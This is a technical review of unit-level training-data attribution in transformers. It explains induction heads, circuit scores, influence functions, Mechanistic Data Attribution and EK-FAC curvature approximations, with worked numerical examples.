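# Tracing learned features and circuits back to the training examples that formed them

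## Background: features, circuits and the influence of training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something that a trained machine-learning model does or contains. Most work in the field is output-level attribution, which starts from an output, such as a sentence written by a language model, and estimates which training documents made it likely. A newer branch, unit-level attribution, builds on mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks and has found internal parts with recognisable functions. Unit-level attribution estimates which training examples gave rise to such a part. A "unit" can be anything from a single neuron to a group of parts that work together.

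### Inside a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. During training, a program feeds it text, computes a loss that is high wherever the actual next token had a low probability, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. The final weights contain no record of which example changed which weight. But developers often save copies of the weights periodically during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the same model at different stages of training. Pythia, a family of small open models often used in this literature, comes with its checkpoints and the order of its training data, so anyone with the hardware can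 rerun part of its training.

Inside the network, each token position carries a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but later layers find there whatever earlier layers have written. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

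$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial representation of the tokens, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two blocks that make up layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take the contribution of one component and examine it, or delete it, by itself.

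The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ turn the residual vector at each position into a query and a key. The head compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to $t$, and a better match gives a larger attention weight:

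$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query vector, often 64 or 128, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights, which depend on the queries and keys, determine how much the head reads from each position. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts content from each position, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the weighted sum of that content into the residual stream at position $t$.

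The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and maps the results back into the stream with a second matrix. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron. An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

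### Induction heads and previous-token heads

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess for the next token is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers and no MLP blocks develop a pair of heads that produces this guess.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends at each position to the token before it. At "sat", it writes information about "cat" into the residual stream. An induction head in the second layer computes its key at "sat" partly from this information, so the key encodes that the previous token was "cat". When the text reaches the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that key. The head then attends to "sat" and copies it, raising the probability of "sat" as the next token. More generally, after a sequence A B ... A, an induction head attends to the token after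 the first A and raises the probability of B. Single-layer models do not develop induction heads because, with no earlier layer to add information about previous tokens, their keys can encode only the token at their own position.

The rule works whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues repeated a sequence of random tokens three times and found that the induction heads still attended to the right places, although such text looks nothing like the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying).

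Olsson and colleagues studied how much of in-context learning these heads explain. In-context learning is the improvement of a model's predictions using earlier text in the same input, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means a greater gain from context. They then followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared abruptly and early, in the same short period as the induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the jump in in-context learning changed to match. In small models, they also ablated, or switched off, the heads after training, and much of the in-context learning disappeared.

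They rated this evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but mainly correlational for large ones. Later ablations are consistent with this evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads left models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters at chance on artificial token sequences that the intact models learned to predict in context. A model of 3 billion parameters lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

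Induction heads have become the main test case for tracing a unit to its training data because their function has an exact definition, they occur in very small models, and they appear within a stretch of training short enough to search.

### Circuits and features

A previous-token head and an induction head form a circuit, a set of units that jointly compute an identifiable function. Barez and colleagues define a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are features or components such as heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset of prompts. Others follow the path that led to one answer.

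Single neurons are awkward to use as nodes because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so each concept is spread over many neurons that it shares with other concepts. Barez and colleagues still regard this as a hypothesis and note that neurons can have mixed responses for other reasons. If the hypothesis is right, the natural unit is a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one neuron.

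A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. It is a separate small network that researchers fit after the language model has finished training. It learns a large dictionary of directions $\phi_i$ and has to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

with most of the strengths $\alpha_i(x)$ at zero for any given input $x$. Each direction in the dictionary is an SAE feature. Many such features respond to one recognisable concept where neurons respond to several, and researchers have changed a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing some of them. Barez and colleagues add that many others may be illusory, or may play no causal part in the model's computation.

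SAE features pose a further difficulty for tracing origins. An attention head has its own weights throughout training, but an SAE feature exists only relative to a dictionary fitted after the language model was trained.

### From a mechanism to its training data

Circuit analysis describes a trained model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that methods for attributing a model's behavior to its components operate mainly at test time. These methods hold the weights fixed, disturb a head or a neuron, and measure the change in output. This can show where a head reads, what it copies and what breaks without it, but not why training produced the head, or whether other data would have produced it later or not at all. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, describe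 the field as "predominantly static". The training snapshots of Olsson and colleagues show when induction heads appear, but every document the model had processed by then remains a candidate cause.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a counterfactual question from statistics to neural networks: how would the model's predictions change if one training example had been missing? The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. This takes one extra training run for every example. Koh and Liang tested their method on handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images. Language models have orders of magnitude more training data, and each run is far more expensive.

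An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. If one example counted very slightly more in the training loss, the weights that minimize the loss would shift slightly. The influence function gives the rate of that shift, and from it the rate at which any smooth function of the weights would change, such as the loss on a test example. The calculation combines the direction in which the example pushes the weights with the curvature of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in that direction. Removing the example amounts to making it count slightly less, so the same rate with its sign reversed predicts the effect of removal.

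Koh and Liang compared such predictions with the results of actual retraining. Using a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, then retrained the classifier without each of them in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. However, the theory assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, so the case for using influence functions on them rests on experiments.

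In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters and searched for the training passages that most influenced given responses. The largest models in earlier applications were image models with 300 million parameters. When a network has not settled at a unique minimum, the estimate describes the effect of a change in the data near the model's existing weights. They therefore expected it to miss "important nonlinear training phenomena", and gave the formation of complex circuits as their first example.

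### Activating, forming and changing a unit

A fragment of an XML file, a format that marks up data with tags, illustrates that caveat. Chen and colleagues show it among the training texts with the highest estimated influence on induction heads. The meaningless string "YnBsaX" appears between two data tags, followed by a line with the entry "ANSIBright", and then appears again between the same tags. Three different questions about this fragment and an induction head are easy to confuse.

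One question is whether the fragment activates the head. A researcher can test this by running the trained model on the fragment and recording where the head attends. The tags and the string both repeat, so a working induction head should be active through most of the last line. But it would also be active on repeated random tokens, which may never appear in the training data. Listing the texts that activate a unit most strongly is a standard way to work out what the unit does, but such lists are poor evidence of which training examples formed it.

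The fragment helped to form the head if the head would have appeared later, or come out weaker, had this text been missing while the head was taking shape. The head may hardly have responded to the fragment at that time. But because the model predicted the second "YnBsaX" badly, the fragment could push the head's query and key matrices towards matching the earlier one. Only another training run with altered data tests this directly. The effect of one fragment among millions is almost certainly too small to measure, so in practice researchers remove or repeat whole groups of influential texts.

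An extra training step on the fragment now would probably change the head's weights very little, because the mature head already makes the second "YnBsaX" likely and the loss there leaves little to correct. A text can therefore contribute a lot to forming a head and still have almost no influence on it at the end of training. Conversely, a training step on a file that was absent from the data when the head formed might change the head noticeably. This could happen if the second string in the file differs from the first by a single letter, because the head would then promote the wrong continuation and the loss would be high.

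An influence function computed from the final weights estimates this last kind of sensitivity. To get a closer estimate of how the head formed, one has to compute the influence function at checkpoints from that period and then check the result by retraining.

### The origins of unit-level attribution

Researchers wanted to connect training data with a model's internal parts before they had a method for doing so. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the work by Grosse and colleagues, described influence functions as a top-down approach and the study of circuits as a bottom-up one. Anthropic expected the two to "meet in the middle". Grosse and colleagues could already break down an example's influence by layer, and Anthropic hoped to go on to identify the neurons and circuits behind a given pattern of generalisation, still starting from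 a model's output.

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found that separate communities were still studying data attribution and component attribution, although both used the same techniques. They changed something and measured the effect, took gradients, or fitted linear approximations. Both kinds of attribution also explain a model's output rather than the components themselves. Data attribution divides the credit for an output among training examples, and component attribution divides it among heads, neurons or layers.

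Unit-level attribution developed into a distinct method in 2025 and 2026. In data attribution, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treated influence as varying with the stage of training, checked its estimates against leave-one-out retraining in a toy model, and then applied them to Pythia. Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA), by Chen and colleagues, made the unit the target. It keeps the influence function but replaces the loss on an output, used in earlier work, with a score of how well one unit performs its function, and it considers only that unit's weights. MDA takes its estimate from the data attribution literature, but its score depends on mechanistic interpretability, because writing a score for a head requires first knowing what the head does.

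## Choosing the unit, its score and the parameters that carry it

To trace an induction head to its training data, a researcher first has to turn "this head copies repeated text" into a number that depends on the head's weights. MDA does this through three choices, which Chen and colleagues write as a triple $(\mu, \pi, f_{\text{probe}})$. The monitoring metric $\mu$ identifies which part of the model is the unit and when it formed during training. The unit score $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how well the unit does its job on a set of test sequences, and MDA attributes changes in this number to training examples. The projection $\pi$ selects a subset of the model's weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, and MDA measures influence only within that subset.

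The metric and the score can be the same function, but they have different requirements. Researchers calculate the metric for every head at many checkpoints, so it should be quick to compute and comparable across heads. It does not need a gradient, but the score must be differentiable because an influence function uses the direction in which the weights must move to raise the score. If the score measures only part of what the unit does, this direction will ignore the weights responsible for the rest. The metric can be cruder, as long as it rises and falls with how strongly the unit performs its role. Using two different measures also makes the later retraining test less circular. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues chose training examples by one measure and judged the retrained models mainly by the other.

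### A previous-token head

The score of a previous-token head is the average attention weight that it gives to the token just before the current one:

$$f_{\text{prev}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,t-1}\big(x^{(m)}\big).$$

Here $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)}$ are sequences of $T$ random tokens, and $A_{t,t-1}$ is the head's attention weight from position $t$ to position $t-1$. The sum starts at the second position because the first has no predecessor. A perfect previous-token head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions still scores 0.29 on six tokens (the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6) and about 0.04 on a hundred.

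The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head might attend to the previous token because of its content, for example when it is an adjective before a noun. Averaging over random tokens removes this effect and leaves the attention that depends on position. The monitoring metric for this head is also its average attention to position $t-1$, so the metric and the score are nearly the same.

Only the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, go into $\theta_{\text{sub}}$. The gradient shows why. For a simplified single head that should attend from position $t$ to position $s^*$, Chen and colleagues derive

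$$\nabla_{W_Q} \log A_{t,s^*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\, W_K\Big(h_{s^*} - \sum_s A_{t,s}\,h_s\Big)h_t^{\top},$$

where $h_s$ is the residual vector that the head reads at position $s$. The bracket is the difference between the vector the head should be reading and the mixture it reads now. A step along this gradient makes the query at $t$ match the key at $s^*$ better than the keys that currently compete with it. Once the head reads only from $s^*$, the bracket is zero. The value and output matrices appear nowhere in the formula, since they have no effect on where a head attends.

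### An induction head

An induction head must find the right token and then promote it. The monitoring metric, the prefix-matching score, covers the first half of this job. Chen and colleagues draw a block of 8 to 20 random tokens and repeat it once. For each token in the second copy, they read off how much the head attends to the position just after the same token in the first copy. With a block of length $L$, the metric is

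$$s_{\text{ind}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A_{L+i,\,i+1}(x)\right],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}_x$ runs over 100 such sequences. In the Pythia models they studied, it starts at a noise level of about 0.1 and reaches 0.4 to 0.5 once the head has formed.

The unit score covers both halves. At the end of a transformer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary, called its logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual vector is a sum, multiplying one head's output by $W_U$ gives that head's own contribution to every logit. (As in the earlier formula for the residual stream, this ignores normalisation.) The score adds up the contributions to the tokens that an induction head should promote:

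$$f_{\text{ind}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{t \in V(x^{(m)})} \Big\langle r_t\big(x^{(m)}\big),\; W_U[:,y_t]\Big\rangle, \qquad r_t = W_O\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,W_V h_s.$$

The set $V(x)$ contains the positions whose token has already occurred in the sequence. For each position $t$ in $V(x)$, the copy target $y_t$ is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence. The head writes the vector $r_t$ into the residual stream at position $t$, and $W_U[:,y_t]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for the copy target.

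In the six-token sequence "lamp river seven lamp river seven", the first three tokens are new, so they contribute nothing to $f_{\text{ind}}$. At position 4, "lamp" last occurred at position 1, so the copy target is the token that followed it, "river". At position 5 the target is "seven". At position 6 it is "lamp", because the second "lamp" followed the earlier "seven". If, for example, the head adds 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 to the logits of these three targets, then $f_{\text{ind}} = 2.7$.

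The prefix-matching score of the same sequence averages only two attention weights, from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3, since the last target lies outside the first copy. If these weights are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.55. Reversing the sign of the head's output matrix leaves the attention weights and the prefix-matching score unchanged, but $f_{\text{ind}}$ drops to −2.7 because the head still attends to the right token but now suppresses it.

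Some heads in trained models suppress tokens. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) projects the output of each head onto the vocabulary in the same way, for prompts in which a false statement competes with a fact the model has learned. Two heads lowered the logit of the false answer by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. Attention weights are never negative, so they could not have shown whether these heads promoted or suppressed the false answer.

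A plausible alternative score is the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the copy target. Unlike $f_{\text{ind}}$, this would include what later layers do with the head's output. But its gradient would shrink whenever the rest of the model already predicted the target confidently, even if the head itself still performed poorly.

Since $f_{\text{ind}}$ depends on where the head attends and what it writes, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ includes all four of the head's matrices. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the experiments, each matrix has 128 × 32 entries, so the head has 16,384 weights, or about 0.1% of the model's total. Restricting the parameters this way leaves out any training text that helps the induction head only through earlier parts of the model, for example by improving the previous-token head it relies on.

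### Attention without function

The prefix-matching score is also differentiable, so it could serve as the unit score as well as the metric. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing $f_{\text{ind}}$ with a prefix-matching score that involves only the query and key matrices. They selected training examples with this score and added them to the training data. These examples promoted the induction head less than examples selected with the full-head score did.

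They conclude that the value and output matrices matter for identifying the right examples. The gradient supports this, because a score computed only from the attention pattern has a gradient of exactly zero with respect to $W_V$ and $W_O$. Such a score gives a text no credit for training the head to copy what it attends to.

A second reason may be that learning the attention half of the job depends on the copying half. Attending to the right token lowers the loss only if the head then does something useful with it, so a head that cannot yet copy gets little training signal to attend to the copy target. Texts that improve the copying half may therefore speed up the attention half later on.

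The experiment changed the choice of score and the choice of weights at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Combining the full-head score with only the query and key matrices would show how much of the difference comes from each.

Other studies also give reasons to distrust attention patterns as evidence of function. Jain and Wallace (2019), reviewed in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), found that very different attention distributions could produce identical predictions, and that the tokens with the most attention often mattered little to the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives a recent example from a transformer trained on a number theory problem, in which many input positions correspond to prime numbers. The model attended most to the positions for 11 and 13. But when the researchers patched activations at single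 positions, the position for 31 had the largest effect on the output, although it received almost no attention, and the position for 11 was not among the top ten.

These two results concern which tokens matter to a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear), bears more directly on the choice of a unit. When the researchers induced three types of sycophancy, one head in layer 26 changed its attention more than any other head under all three. But the head had no causal role. Its attention had shifted in response to information already in the residual stream. Anyone who had picked a "sycophancy head" by its attention pattern and traced it to training data would have explained the origin of a head that didn't cause the sycophancy.

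Chen and colleagues still rely on attention for their monitoring metric, so they checked it by ablation. They built sequences in which a random pattern A B C appears, followed by a gap and then by A B, so that the correct next token is C. They then set the output of the head $h$ to zero and measured how far the logit of C fell:

$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{clean}}(C) - \ell_{h \leftarrow 0}(C).$$

Unlike $f_{\text{ind}}$, this difference includes what later layers do with the head's output. In Pythia-14M, $\Delta_h$ rose during the same part of training as the prefix-matching score. The two measures also ranked models in the same order after the researchers removed or repeated influential training examples. The metric is therefore a good stand-in for the function of this head. However, the researchers' curves come from their smallest model, and the metric could be less reliable in a larger one,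 where more heads can contribute to the same function.

### Neurons and the choice of test text

For neurons in an MLP block, Chen and colleagues propose the maximum or mean activation as the monitoring metric, but they report no experiment on neurons. The architecture suggests which weights to include. A neuron's activation depends on one row of the block's first matrix, and what it adds to the residual stream depends on one column of the second. A score based on activation alone needs only the row, while a score based on the neuron's effect on the logits needs both. In Pythia-14M this comes to 128 or 256 weights, leaving aside biases. (For an SAE feature there are no such weights to select.)

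The harder choice for a neuron is which text to score it on. Random tokens suit a head whose function involves position or repetition, but a neuron that responds to dates might not activate on them. The researcher has to supply texts with dates, and the choice of texts affects the result. If every text contains "4 July", the traced training examples may be about American independence, even if the neuron responds to all kinds of dates.

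The same mistake can occur with heads. Suppose a researcher scored an induction head on "New York City New York City". The head could raise the logit of "York" at the second "New" without attending to earlier tokens, because it had learned that "York" often follows "New". It would get a high $f_{\text{ind}}$, and the influence estimate would favour documents that mention New York. With random tokens, no such fixed association helps on average. Chen and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many random sequences, so that it reflects copying in general. They also repeated the attribution with different random seeds and found that the top-ranked training examples stayed largely the same.

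Scores on random sequences measure only literal copying. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads they had identified by literal copying also seemed to complete more abstract patterns, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the current ones. Training texts that support this looser matching are credited only to the extent that they also improve exact copying.

### One head in one training run

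Chen and colleagues focus on the strongest induction head in each model, which in Pythia-14M is head 3 in layer 3. Such a label is meaningful only within one training run, because the head with the same label in another run may do something unrelated. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds, on simple stories with an added task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads for it.

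Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping Pythia's original random seeds and data order, so that a head in the altered run corresponds to the same head in the original one. But changing the data can itself shift induction from some heads to others. In Pythia-14M, their changes moved the induction scores of individual heads by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and it stopped acting as an induction head.

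This makes a weaker head difficult to interpret. The model may have become worse at induction, or other heads may have taken over. The head was also selected because it was the strongest in the original run, so any reshuffling of roles is more likely to make it look weaker than stronger. Comparison runs with random changes to the data show how large this bias is.

Xu's method for finding circuits starts from a group of heads. It measures how strongly each head in the model attends to the induction target and keeps those whose attention is at least 50 times what an even spread would give. It then removes the whole group and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one of the six small models, removing four heads cut accuracy on the code-word task from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had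 no effect. For induction, Xu reports a necessary group of three to six heads in every larger model tested. The evidence is weaker in the three largest, where performance on the synthetic induction test was between 1% and 5% even before any heads were removed.

MDA could use such a group as its unit by summing $f_{\text{ind}}$ over the heads and including all their weights. The total score would then change little if one head in the group took over from another, so a large drop would be better evidence that the model had become worse at induction.

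## Computing each training example's influence on the unit

Once a unit has a differentiable score, MDA uses the classical influence function to estimate how much each training example raised or lowered that score. The derivation holds for any differentiable score, not only for the loss on an output.

### The influence formula

Let $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples, and suppose that training has reached weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. If one example $z$ now gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum shifts to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the altered loss is zero:

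$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Because the shift is small, $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)$ is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the minimum $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, so keeping only the terms proportional to $\epsilon$ gives

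$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The chain rule turns this shift in the weights into a rate of change for the score $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \left.\frac{d f(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

A training step on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the movement in directions where the loss curves sharply. The dot product with $\nabla f$ then measures how much the resulting movement raises the score.

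MDA restricts all three factors to the unit's weights:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}^{\top}\; \hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\; \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z).$$

The hat marks an approximation to the Hessian. $L(z)$ is still the whole model's loss on the training text, but the formula treats only the unit's weights as changing when $z$ is upweighted, and holds the rest of the model fixed.

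A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight raises the unit's score. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in the score is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/N$. With a million training examples, removing a text with an influence of 1.5 should lower the score by 0.0000015.

When a paper measures influence on a loss, negative values usually mark helpful examples, because a helpful example lowers the loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* follows this convention. Its toy model learns the properties of animals and plants, and "dog" has a negative influence on "sparrow" early in training, when it helps the model learn about sparrows. Some papers reverse the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a loss changes when an example gets less weight, so its positive values mark helpful examples.

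### Curvature and damping in a small example

Suppose a unit has two weights, the Hessian is $H = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, and the gradient of the score is $\nabla f = (2, 1)$. Three training texts have the following loss gradients.

| Text | Loss gradient | Raw gradient product | Influence | Influence with damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
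| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The raw gradient product, $-\nabla f \cdot \nabla L(z)$, is proportional to the change in the score after one small step of plain gradient descent on the text. By this measure, text A raises the score the most. Text C has no effect, because the decrease it causes through the first weight cancels the increase it causes through the second.

The influence formula divides each movement by the curvature. For C it gives

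$$-\left(2\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1\cdot(-2)\right) = 1.5.$$

The overall training loss has four times as much curvature along the first weight as along the second. Dividing by the curvature cuts A's influence to a quarter of its raw product and removes most of C's harm, so C now ranks first.

Dividing by the curvature also makes the influences independent of the scale chosen for each weight. If a researcher rescaled the first weight so that its values doubled, its curvature would fall from 4 to 1 and every gradient along it would halve. The raw products would become 1, 1 and 1.5, but the influences would stay the same.

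The curvature correction also matters in real models. Grosse and colleagues ranked training texts for an 810-million-parameter model with and without it. The texts with the largest raw products had no noticeable relationship to the query, but the top texts under the correction clearly shared tokens with it.

The last column of the table adds damping, a constant $\lambda$ that researchers add to the curvature in every direction before inverting it. With $\lambda = 1$, the matrix becomes $\text{diag}(5, 2)$ and A ranks first again. In this example, C ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and A ranks first when it is above. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, C ranks last and the order is the same as for the raw products. Heavy damping always restores that order because it makes the differences in curvature negligible.

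*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) gives two reasons for damping. Damping keeps the estimated weight change small enough for the expansion to be accurate, and it keeps the problem solvable when the loss curves downwards in some direction, as it can in a neural network. For example, if the curvature along the second weight were −0.5 instead of 1, the undamped influence of B would be −2, even though a training step on B raises the score. With $\lambda = 1$, the influence would be 2.

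Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the example, $\lambda$ would be 0.25 and C would still rank first. The formulas Chen and colleagues give for MDA contain no damping term, although without one, any direction with an estimated curvature near zero would dominate the scores.

Evidence on how much the choice of damping value matters comes from output-level attribution and is mixed. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) judged scores by how well they predicted the results of retraining on subsets of the data, and found that accuracy often rose to a single peak and then fell as damping increased. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that, in image-generating diffusion models, any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well with K-FAC, the curvature approximation on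 which MDA's method builds, but two competing methods were more sensitive to the value. The direct way to find the best value is to retrain the model many times, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The induction head in Pythia-14M has 16,384 weights, so its Hessian has about 268 million entries. This matrix fits in the memory of a single GPU, so researchers could check approximations against an exact calculation. But a head in the larger open model OLMo-2-7B has about 2.1 million weights, and its Hessian would have over 4 trillion entries.

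Chen and colleagues therefore use eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues had used it to compute influence functions for language models, but only for the weights in MLP blocks, treating the attention weights as fixed.

EK-FAC starts by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature from how the loss depends on the model's outputs and drops the curvature from how the outputs depend on the weights. Unlike the Hessian's, its curvature is never negative in any direction. For a language model, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, if one draws the target tokens from the model's own predictions instead of the training text.

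The next step uses the structure of a linear layer $y = Wx$. At one token position, the gradient for $W$ is the outer product $g x^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$. The curvature is then an average over inputs and output gradients together. Plain K-FAC treats the two as independent and averages them separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x x^{\top} \otimes g g^{\top}\right] \approx \Sigma_x \otimes \Sigma_g, \qquad \Sigma_x = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}], \quad \Sigma_g = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}].$$

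The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two small factors. The Pythia-14M head has 8,192 query and key weights, so their full curvature matrix has about 67 million entries. K-FAC replaces it with a 128 × 128 matrix and a 64 × 64 matrix.

The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are the directions along which it only stretches, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching, which here are curvatures. In K-FAC, each eigenvector combines an eigenvector $u_j$ of $\Sigma_x$ with an eigenvector $v_i$ of $\Sigma_g$, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients:

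$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(v_i^{\top} G\, u_j\right)^2\right].$$

Here $G$ is the gradient for $W$, summed over all the tokens in a text. To multiply a gradient by the inverse curvature, the program expresses it in these directions, divides each coordinate by $\Lambda_{ij}$ plus any damping, and converts the result back to the original weight coordinates.

The correction can matter when an input and an output gradient are large at the same token positions. Suppose both equal 1 at the same tenth of positions and 0 elsewhere. The average of each squared is 0.1, and K-FAC multiplies these averages to estimate a curvature of 0.01. The true average of the product is 0.1, so K-FAC's estimate is ten times too low, and inverting it makes the influence through this direction ten times too high. Induction heads may be prone to this error because the inputs they match and the gradients they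 receive both depend on repetition in the text.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost with each approximation, using small MLPs trained on images of handwritten digits. Better approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error. But Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained language models with GPT-2's architecture, found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC. They had compressed the gradients first, and they judged the scores by whether the top-ranked texts contained a relevant fact or grammatical construction. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither study measured influence on an internal unit's score.

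EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and corrects only the eigenvalues, which give the curvature along them. Hong and colleagues point out that if the true curvature has eigenvectors that do not split into an input part and an output part, changing the eigenvalues cannot recover them.

### The blocks of an attention head

EK-FAC normally treats each weight matrix as a separate block and sets the curvature between blocks to zero. For an attention head, this would put the query and key matrices in separate blocks. But attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other.

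Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by stacking $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into a single matrix. Both multiply the same residual vector $x$, so the stacked matrix still has the form $y = Wx$ that K-FAC requires. Its gradient covariance $\Sigma_g$ includes the covariance between query and key gradients. Multiplying the two matrices together would not work, because the attention scores would then be quadratic in the weights that training adjusts.

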